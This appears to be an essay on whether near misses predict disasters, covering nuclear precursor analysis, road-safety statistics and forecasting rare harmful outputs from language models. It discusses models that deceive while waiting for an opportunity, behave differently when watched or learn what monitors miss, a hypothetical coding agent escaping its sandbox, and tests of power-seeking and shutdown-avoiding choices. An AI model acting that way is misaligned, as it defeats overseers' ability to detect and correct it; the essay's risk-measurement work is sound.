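Failed attempts at deception might still come before a successful one. People vary in how well they deceive, and others learn to expect deception by catching the unskilled. Models from different developers should also vary, and some may act too soon. Copies of one model are less likely to provide this warning, since they may all wait for the same opportunity. A model that is waiting must also restrain itself very reliably over many sessions. If it gives itself away in one session in 10,000, its chance of getting through 50,000 sessions undetected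 is under 1 per cent. That calculation treats sessions as independent, though, and a model that recognises when people are watching could do much better.

A stronger reply is that precursors include conditions as well as behaviour. A model that is waiting to cause harm can avoid misbehaving in the meantime, but it still needs an opportunity. Even if the count of misbehaviour fell to zero, people could still look for hazard-specific precursors, such as a password that grants too much access or an agent that no one is monitoring.

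The last argument is that developers may remove a warning sign without fixing its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model behaves badly, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what produced it. They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which NASA engineers traced to a probable fault in a silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant line. Gwern, a writer on AI, has a similar worry about "Sydney", the erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Gwern expects that later models can still produce Sydney unless developers deliberately prevent it, but that it will seldom appear in ordinary use.

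Unlike Heinrich's critics, someone who makes this argument can accept the common-cause hypothesis, because training may make minor failures rare without removing the cause they share with disasters. Texas City's incident count was similarly low partly because of how managers responded to reports. The site's 2005 business plan noted that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

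Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. If a model improves only on the tests used in training, the cause of the behaviour probably remains. They also need to record how often the behaviour occurred before retraining, since the lower rate afterwards may be a poor guide to the risk.

### Warning shots

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an event short of catastrophe that alerts people to the danger. Several writers think such events will happen, or already have, but doubt they will change much. Gwern argues that calling an event a warning shot is an interpretation, because what one person takes as a warning, another can dismiss as a minor bug that a patch will fix. Some people at OpenAI, for instance, considered the 2026 Hugging Face breach a one-off.

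Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments mostly did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although the possibility of a laboratory origin alone might have led them to do so.

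*Warning shots a theory* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that governments may act without a catastrophe, because concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and job losses could add to the pressure. Its argument relies heavily on the writer's own experience of changing opinion. Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, make a more practical proposal in an interview, *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026). Their framework would track signs that people are losing control of AI and report them to policymakers. This is close to Hopkins's advice, since it follows one hazard rather than AI incidents in general.

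Such tracking will achieve little if people argue afterwards about what each sign means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how this happened with deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the essay, AI safety researchers had once agreed that seeing it would be reason enough to stop, but when an experiment appeared to show it, they disagreed about what the result meant. The essay's author had worked out years earlier what certain abilities would imply, and needed only the release of ChatGPT to be convinced. Developers could prepare in the same way by deciding before a test which results would make them halt a release, though only for failures they have already imagined.

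## The view that near misses are useful only inside a probability model

Every near miss is evidence of danger, because something went wrong, and of safety, because something else prevented an accident. People who see the same kind of near miss many times tend to find it reassuring. The National Academy of Engineering describes this happening at NASA. Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on 65 of the 79 missions with photographs good enough to check, and debris hit the orbiter. The shuttle kept returning safely, so engineers came to regard the foam as an acceptable risk. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced Columbia's left wing, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

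Ten years earlier, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had estimated the chance that foam would damage the heat shield badly enough to let hot gas through, and concluded that the problem deserved attention. Their approach illustrates the third view, that a close call means little until someone calculates how close it came. The nuclear industry has made such calculations for longer than any other industry.

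### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened nine times and stuck open. The operators misread their instruments for a while but stopped the sequence before it did any damage. The plant's managers wrote up the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside the plant. A year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread their instruments too, and part of the reactor core melted.

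In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first attempt to calculate the chance of each kind of accident at a commercial nuclear plant. A committee that reviewed it in 1978 advised the NRC to apply the study's methods to precursors when they occurred. This advice led to the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC started in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, and which now analyses such events.

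An appendix to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the most serious precursors since the early 1970s and gives the stuck valve at Davis-Besse a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. It gives a 3 in 100 chance to an event at the same plant that December, when a test showed that neither emergency feedwater pump worked properly. Anyone using these figures in early 1978 would have worried about the pumps long before the valve.

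That would have been reasonable, since closed valves also cut off the emergency feedwater at Three Mile Island. But the figure of 1 in 1,000 measures only how close Davis-Besse came to core damage that day. A near miss can score low on that measure and still hold an important lesson for operators elsewhere, who in this case needed to know that a stuck valve could mislead them.

### From an event to a number

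The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of main feedwater (the main water supply to the steam generators). The tree branches at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. Some paths end safely and others end in core damage. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first trees, which covered only four starting events: loss of main feedwater, loss of outside power, a small coolant leak and a broken steam line. The analysts had to draw special trees for events that did not fit.

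The process today has five steps:

1. **Collect reports.** The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, so hiding a failure is difficult.
2. **Screen them.** A contractor discards about 85 per cent of the reports as too minor to analyse.
3. **Put the event into the model.** An analyst takes the plant's risk model and sets whatever failed to "failed". The safeguards that worked keep their usual chance of failure, even though they worked on the day.
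4. **Allow for recovery.** The analyst estimates the chance that the crew would have repaired the fault or found another way to cool the reactor.
5. **Calculate, rank and add up.** The model gives the chance of core damage, which the NRC uses to rank the event and to track the industry's total risk.

The third step separates this method from ordinary incident investigation, because it treats each success as partly luck, with known odds. In symbols,

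$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{\substack{\text{safeguards that must} \\ \text{still fail on that path}}} P(\text{failure})$$

where each probability of failure takes account of what has already failed on that path.

For a fault that nobody noticed at the time, the analyst calculates how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five of those days, the analyst must account for the time when both may have been unavailable, even though no alarm sounded and nothing happened.

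Whether an event counts as a precursor depends heavily on how long it lasts. In May 2024, while half of a cooling system at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was out for maintenance, an operator disabled the other half by closing the wrong valve. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event did not count as a precursor.

An event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant precursors to Congress. The threshold can be higher when a reactor has shut down automatically, so that routine shutdowns don't fill the list. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes and cut outside power to some of the safety equipment. The estimated chance of core damage was 6 in a million, below the threshold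 of 18 in a million for that plant, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

The most recent significant precursor was in 2002, at Davis-Besse again. The analysts combined several faults, including cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel, and estimated the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. The plant appears seven times on the list.

The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total risk by less than a fifth.

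### The first estimate, and the dispute about it

The programme's first results covered 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, started with about 19,400 reports, examined 529 closely and identified 169 precursors. By combining the chances of core damage, they estimated that American reactors had suffered severe core damage at a rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for one year is a reactor-year.)

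The Reactor Safety Study had estimated the rate of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. The new estimate was between 34 and 90 times higher, but it covered severe core damage, which doesn't always involve a melt. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the new estimate. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the new study, wrote in the preface that the true rate might be two or three times higher than the estimate, or ten to a hundred times lower. With that much uncertainty, the two studies may not have disagreed.

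The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), redid the calculations and got lower figures for nearly every event. Science Applications, the firm whose staff had written the 1982 study, asked a separate team to review the dispute. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, show how far apart the two sides were on the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, which began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. The two sides used comparable event trees but put different numbers on the branches:

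| Chance of losing | 1982 study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling water | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| The ability to lower the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling water | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Resulting chance of core damage** | **0.39** | **under 0.004** |

The two results differ by a factor of about a hundred, mostly because of the first row, where the analysts had to judge whether the crew could have restored a damaged system. In the NRC's current list, the fire still has a 4 in 10 chance of leading to core damage.

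Basin and colleagues concluded that the study's ranking of events was reasonable, but that its overall rate was only a rough indicator of past performance and not a prediction. They also thought it meaningless to compare that rate directly with a detailed study of one plant. But even the ranking depended on who did the judging. An event ranked 44th in the study was near the top of INPO's list.

INPO also objected to how the study added up events. The study counted Three Mile Island as 1 because its core had actually been damaged, then added fractions for events that had ended safely. Basin and colleagues defended this as a recognised method that raised the estimate only slightly.

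An invented example shows why the objection has force. Suppose that a plant faces 1,000 emergencies and has two independent safeguards, which fail with chances of 0.1 and 0.05. Both will fail in about 5 emergencies, so 5 is the right answer. Now score every event in which at least one safeguard failed:

- The first safeguard fails alone 95 times. Each event scores 0.05, for a total of 4.75.
- The second fails alone 45 times. Each event scores 0.1, for a total of 4.5.
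- Both fail 5 times. Each event scores 1, for a total of 5.

The sum is 14.25, nearly three times the correct figure. Only one route leads to disaster here, but the method counts it once through each safeguard's failures and again through the disasters themselves. To avoid this, the analyst can choose one point on the route and score every event there. The first safeguard fails 100 times in all, so scoring its failures gives 100 times 0.05, or 5. Basin's team mentioned a similar remedy for Three Mile Island: counting only the start of the accident as a precursor and treating the rest as a matter of probability.

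*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) developed a Bayesian alternative to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the simple sum with three other methods on events from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true rate of core damage, so the comparison could show how far the methods differed but not which was right.

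The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison reports that the analysts attributed the drop to more reliable systems and extra protective features. Part of the drop must also reflect that no other meltdown occurred in those two years. Sattison warns against reading a long-term trend into the programme's reports, because the NRC often changed its selection rules and models.

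### An AI agent with two safeguards left

The same arithmetic works for an AI agent. Suppose that a company's coding agent sometimes gets out of its sandbox. Two safeguards remain. An automated monitor should halt the agent, and fails to do so 1 time in 10. A human reviewer should then reject any harmful code before it reaches customers, and misses it 1 time in 20. If these failures are independent, the chance that an escape ends in severe failure is

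$$0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

With 20 escapes a year, the company should expect 0.1 severe failures a year, or one every ten years.

Now suppose the reviewer relies on the monitor's summary of what the agent did. When the monitor catches nothing, the summary looks clean, and the reviewer misses the harmful code half the time. Because of this dependent failure, the chance per escape rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the expected number of severe failures rises to 1 a year.

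The company's incident log could look the same in both cases, showing 20 escapes a year, most of which the monitor stopped. The risk differs tenfold because of how often the reviewer fails *when the monitor has already failed*, a rate the log doesn't contain. Measuring the reviewer's performance on ordinary code would not reveal it.

Near misses can help here because they can be used to check the model's assumptions. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if two failures tend to happen together, precursors that involve both will be more common than the model predicts. A company could run 1,000 drills in which it plants harmful code and gives the reviewer the monitor's summary as usual. If the safeguards are independent, both should miss the code in about 5 drills. If both miss it in 50, the company has learned before an accident that the safeguards tend to fail together.

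### Checking close calls against real crashes

Reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the calculated chances of an accident are right. Cars crash often enough for researchers to test whether close calls predict crashes, and researchers can measure how close each call was. One common measure is the time between one car leaving a patch of road and another car on a crossing path reaching it. A gap of several seconds is ordinary, half a second is alarming, and zero means they collide.

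Researchers estimate the rate of collisions from near-collisions using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. The analyst keeps only the most extreme measurements and fits a curve to how quickly their number falls as they become more extreme. Suppose that cameras at a junction record 1,000 gaps under 1 second, 100 under 0.75 seconds, 10 under 0.5 and 1 under 0.25. The number falls by a factor of ten with each quarter of a second. If the pattern continues to zero, the expected number of collisions is 0.1, or one for every ten such periods of filming, even though the cameras have never recorded one.

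Real data rarely thin out so neatly, so analysts often use a more flexible curve. If $X$ measures how close a call was, with higher values for smaller gaps, and $u$ is the level above which calls count as extreme, then

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $y$ is the distance beyond that level, $\sigma$ sets how quickly more extreme values become rarer, and $\xi$ sets whether that decline speeds up or slows down as $y$ increases. The analyst estimates $\sigma$ and $\xi$ from the near-collisions, then calculates the chance that the gap reaches zero. A small error in $\xi$ can change the result a great deal, because collisions lie beyond most or all of the data.

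The method also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near-collision. This is plausible for drivers who misjudge a gap and brake late, since some of them will brake a little too late. It is less plausible for a driver who has fallen asleep, who may have no close calls before the crash. The disagreement over the common-cause hypothesis therefore applies here too, because it bears on whether a curve fitted to near-collisions also describes collisions.

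Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested the method in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They observed 12 junctions with traffic lights for about eight hours each and predicted right-angle collisions without using crash records. At seven of the junctions, the prediction fell within the range consistent with the crash records. This result is encouraging but modest, because crash records for a single junction are sparse, which makes that range wide. The researchers estimated that reliable predictions would need three to six weeks of observation.

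For the 100-Car study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year. They recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which somebody had to swerve or brake hard to avoid a collision. Feng Guo, Sheila Klauer and colleagues compared the two in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010). Crashes and near-crashes rose and fell together, and the researchers found no evidence that their causes differed. But estimates based on near-crashes understated how much a risk factor, such as looking away from the road, raised the chance of a crash. One would expect this if distracted drivers are less likely than attentive ones to react in time to avoid a collision.

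Most of the 69 crashes were minor, and the police heard about only a small share of them. The study is therefore much weaker evidence that near-crashes predict fatal crashes than that they predict minor ones, for which the evidence is good.

Hard braking is easier to record than near-crashes because phones and cars can detect it automatically. In 2026 Yechen Li, Feng Guo and colleagues at Google reported that stretches of road in California and Virginia with more hard braking also had higher crash rates. This helps a highway authority decide which junction to rebuild. It doesn't show that regulators can use hard braking to rank driverless cars by safety, because a company can make its whole fleet brake earlier or later with a software update, which may change the link between braking and crashing.

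Disengagements, in which a test car's software hands control to a human or the human takes it, are an even less reliable guide. California has for years required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and city streets produce more takeovers than empty highways, so a company can lower its count without making its software safer. To make the count informative, engineers would have to replay each takeover in simulation and estimate what the car would have done if the human had not stepped in, just as the NRC asks what a reactor's remaining safeguards would have done.

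### What is missing for AI agents

Sattison argues that an industry needs mature risk assessment before a precursor programme can work. Its analysts must be confident that they have identified the possible accident sequences and that their models need only small changes to fit a particular plant. AI developers have neither a list of accident sequences nor known failure rates for their safeguards.

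The list is harder to draw up for AI. Reactor analysts mostly worry about one outcome, damage to the core, and work backwards from it, but an AI agent can cause serious harm in many unrelated ways. The incidents of 2026 included a false tip to the police, malicious code in a public project and visa applications on a live government site, and a tree for one would be little use for the others. The National Academy of Engineering accepts that, for a new technology, it may be impossible to define precisely which events people should report.

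Failure rates are also harder to estimate for an AI agent than for plant equipment. A plant can test a pump every month for years and count the failures, and the pump will not perform better during a test. An agent may recognise a test and behave differently, or learn what a monitor overlooks. Developers also replace their models every few months, so earlier failure rates may not apply to the current model. Basin and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the nuclear data, since every repair made the older failure rates less relevant to the repaired plant.

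Driving researchers don't need a full list of paths to a collision because they can measure the gap between two cars, which reaches zero when they collide. AI agents have no general equivalent of this gap, though the probability that a language model gives a forbidden answer may provide one for a narrow class of failures.

A developer can still build a small tree for one deployment and one kind of harm, such as a coding agent that might publish malicious code. Many of the numbers would be guesses, but they can still show which safeguard to test first. In the example above, the most important factor is whether the reviewer notices what the monitor missed, and the company could test that in an afternoon of drills.

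Events that don't fit the tree would also be valuable. Sattison observes that when analysts can't fit a noteworthy event into their model, the model may be inadequate. In 1990, after more than a decade of practice, the nuclear programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked information. AI developers should expect to set aside a larger share at first and keep those cases, because they show which paths are missing from the tree.

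## Whether a refusal that sometimes fails predicts failures at deployment scale

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 harmful requests to a model and it refuses them all. The true rate of harmful answers could be zero, or it could be so low that 1,000 requests happened to miss it. If the rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of a clean record over $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time comes from

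$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model refuses every one of n harmful test requests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 requests, the bound is 0.3 per cent. If users send the model a million similar requests, up to about 3,000 harmful answers would be consistent with the clean test record.

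A developer would need 3 million refusals in a row to show that fewer than one request in a million draws a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in $n$, the number of times it appears in $n$ samples is almost always zero. A count of zero can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller.

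Finding a failure that nobody has thought to look for takes even more data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. That bound is nearly seven times weaker than the one the rule of three gives for a known failure.

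### Asking again

The rule of three counts all refusals equally, but some are much closer to failing than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one model might answer a harmful request once in ten tries and another once in a billion. Both would probably refuse the first time. The chance that a model answers is called its elicitation probability, and a tester can estimate it by giving the model the same prompt many times.

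In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
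|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On single answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe. Over 10,000 tries, Llama gives harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests.

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the figures in the right-hand column, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. A judge that wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would alone make 63 per cent of the requests appear to have drawn a harmful answer. The judge must have made fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's answers, or Olmo's figure would be well above 17.9 per cent. If the judge errs equally often on every model, its errors account for at most a quarter of Llama's 74 per cent.

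Larsen, who tried each prompt 20 times and often got both refusals and answers, also found that refusals are much less stable on some subjects than others. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89 per cent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 tries got the same verdict, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Many cases in which a model refuses and then complies therefore involve requests whose harm is debatable, and a developer who counts them all will include many that could never lead to serious harm.

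The elicitation probability is also hard to estimate from a single episode. One harmful answer in 20 tries is consistent with any probability from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. Even one harmful answer shows that the refusal can fail, which is a good reason to test that prompt more thoroughly.

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model refuses even more than chance does. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the models under test. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The typical effect is smaller, but a developer who precisely measures the failure rate for one wording still knows little about the rate for the next user's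 wording.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the change:

$$p = \text{average of} \left[ h \times \frac{P_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{altered}}(\text{answer})} \right]$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.0001, or 1 in 20,000. The method matched ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

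### Many attempts at many prompts

If each try at a prompt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and almost 100 per cent after 10,000.

The average over many prompts rises more slowly, because some prompts have a tiny $p$ and go on failing long after the rest have succeeded. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain a pattern that earlier researchers had found in such averages. If $A(k)$ is the average success rate after $k$ tries, then for many models

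$$-\ln A(k) \approx c\,k^{-d}$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants. Each prompt follows the first formula, and the power law comes from how the prompts' values of $p$ are spread out near zero. In data on 159 harmful prompts, several commercial models fitted this account. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law, and its success rate rose faster, because every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of tries. It had no very resistant prompts to hold the average down.

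The resistant prompts largely determine the result after many tries, but a small test measures them least accurately. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the early results and extending it. The points on that line reuse the same samples, so they are not independent, and a trend that dominates the first hundred tries may fade later. They instead use the number of successes on each prompt to estimate how $p$ varies across prompts, then calculate the average result from that estimate. With 10,000 samples in total, this method predicted results based on 10,000 samples *per prompt* much more accurately than the straight line did.

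Kazdan and colleagues assume that every try has the same chance of success. That assumption fits a user who repeatedly presses "regenerate", but not an attacker who changes the request after each refusal, because those changes may improve the attacker's chances.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model mostly receives new prompts rather than the same one thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work mainly at Anthropic and tried to predict the highest elicitation probability among many future prompts from a small test set. Their method can give a warning even if the model refused every prompt in the test. It has five steps:

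1. **Measure.** Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. **Convert.** Turn each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A higher probability gives a higher score. A probability of 1 in a million scores −2.63, 1 in 10,000 scores −2.22, and one half scores 0.37.
3. **Rank.** Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share $S(\psi)$ of all prompts that would score higher.
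4. **Fit.** Draw the best straight line through those ten points, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
5. **Extend.** Follow the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which road safety researchers use to estimate collisions from near-collisions. Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy to how language models improve with more training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the line depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

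Let $Q(n)$ be the score in the fifth step. By definition, a share $1/n$ of prompts lies above it, so

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b$$

The left side equals $-\ln n$, and solving for $Q(n)$ gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues print this formula with $\ln n - b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

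Here is an invented example. The worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.000001, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.0001. The value of $-\ln p$ has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | measured |
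| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | forecast |

For this line, $a$ is about −5.7 and $b$ about −19.5. With the printed sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be over 99 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. An error that large would have ruined the published forecasts, so the sign is probably wrong only in the printed formula.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability during a deployment to measure how close the model is to misbehaving. This would make it a leading indicator, though the amount of warning would depend on traffic. In the example, the highest probability should reach 1 per cent after about 51,000 prompts. A developer who makes the forecast after 1,000 prompts has 50 days to act if users send 1,000 a day, but little more than an hour if they send a million.

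The overall risk depends on all the prompts, not just the worst one, because small probabilities add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99 per cent. The method can also forecast this overall chance by combining the measured probabilities with the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing dangerous information, although a model could give the same information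 in many other words.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, was too low 72 per cent of the time. For a developer, forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes the model look safer than it is.

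The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large miss could be a difference between two very small numbers. Still, a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will miss badly.

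In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether any contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. When the highest probability was below one half in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecasts predicted this rise 75 per cent of the time. Dividing that rate by how often the forecasts predict a rise that doesn't happen would give a likelihood ratio.

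Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, each setting it up as an assistant in a field such as medicine or sales. It then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of questions.

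Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing option A on a question about shutdown is very different from resisting a real shutdown. The tests of dangerous information have a similar limitation, because an answer does harm only if somebody can use it. These forecasts therefore predict unwanted outputs, which are precursors of severe failures. The chance that an output leads to harm needs a separate estimate.

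The tests also covered at most three orders of magnitude, from about 100 prompts to about 100,000, whereas popular models receive billions. Extending the invented example to a billion prompts gives the worst prompt a probability of about 45 per cent, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users whose requests change. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can fail badly even without such changes. They used real user prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast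 from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

They identify three sources of error. The first is noise in the few highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is that the true pattern may bend away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

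The third can easily happen. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 random prompts will contain none of them 90 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and no line fitted to those scores can reveal the dangerous ones.

This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the tests of dangerous information, Jones and colleagues had one model write all the requests about a substance from the same instructions, so the requests were probably similar. WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims.

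Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case on unseen prompts and report good results, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30 per cent to predict the other 70 per cent. Rewordings of the same request would have ended up in both sets, so the test covered new wordings more than new requests. The second set was also only slightly more than twice the size of the first.

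*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a method for precisely estimating individual rare-event probabilities, and suggests using the results in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Measuring individual prompts more precisely would reduce noise in the scores, but it would not account for kinds of prompt missing from the evaluation.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the answer depends on which prompts one counts. They generate prompts at random by a fixed recipe, then approach the rare behaviour in stages. If 10 per cent of prompts pass a first threshold, 10 per cent of those pass a second, and 10 per cent of those pass a third, the estimated probability is

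$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

At each stage, Eshra and colleagues generate new prompts similar to those that passed, so they need far fewer tries than ordinary sampling. They tested 12 models for excessively long answers, and ten of those also for repetitive answers. The probabilities varied considerably with the recipe for generating prompts, so they recommend using the probabilities to compare models under the same recipe, not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

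### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast failures in the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third, and forecasts improved on 33 of 40 sets of prompts held out of training.

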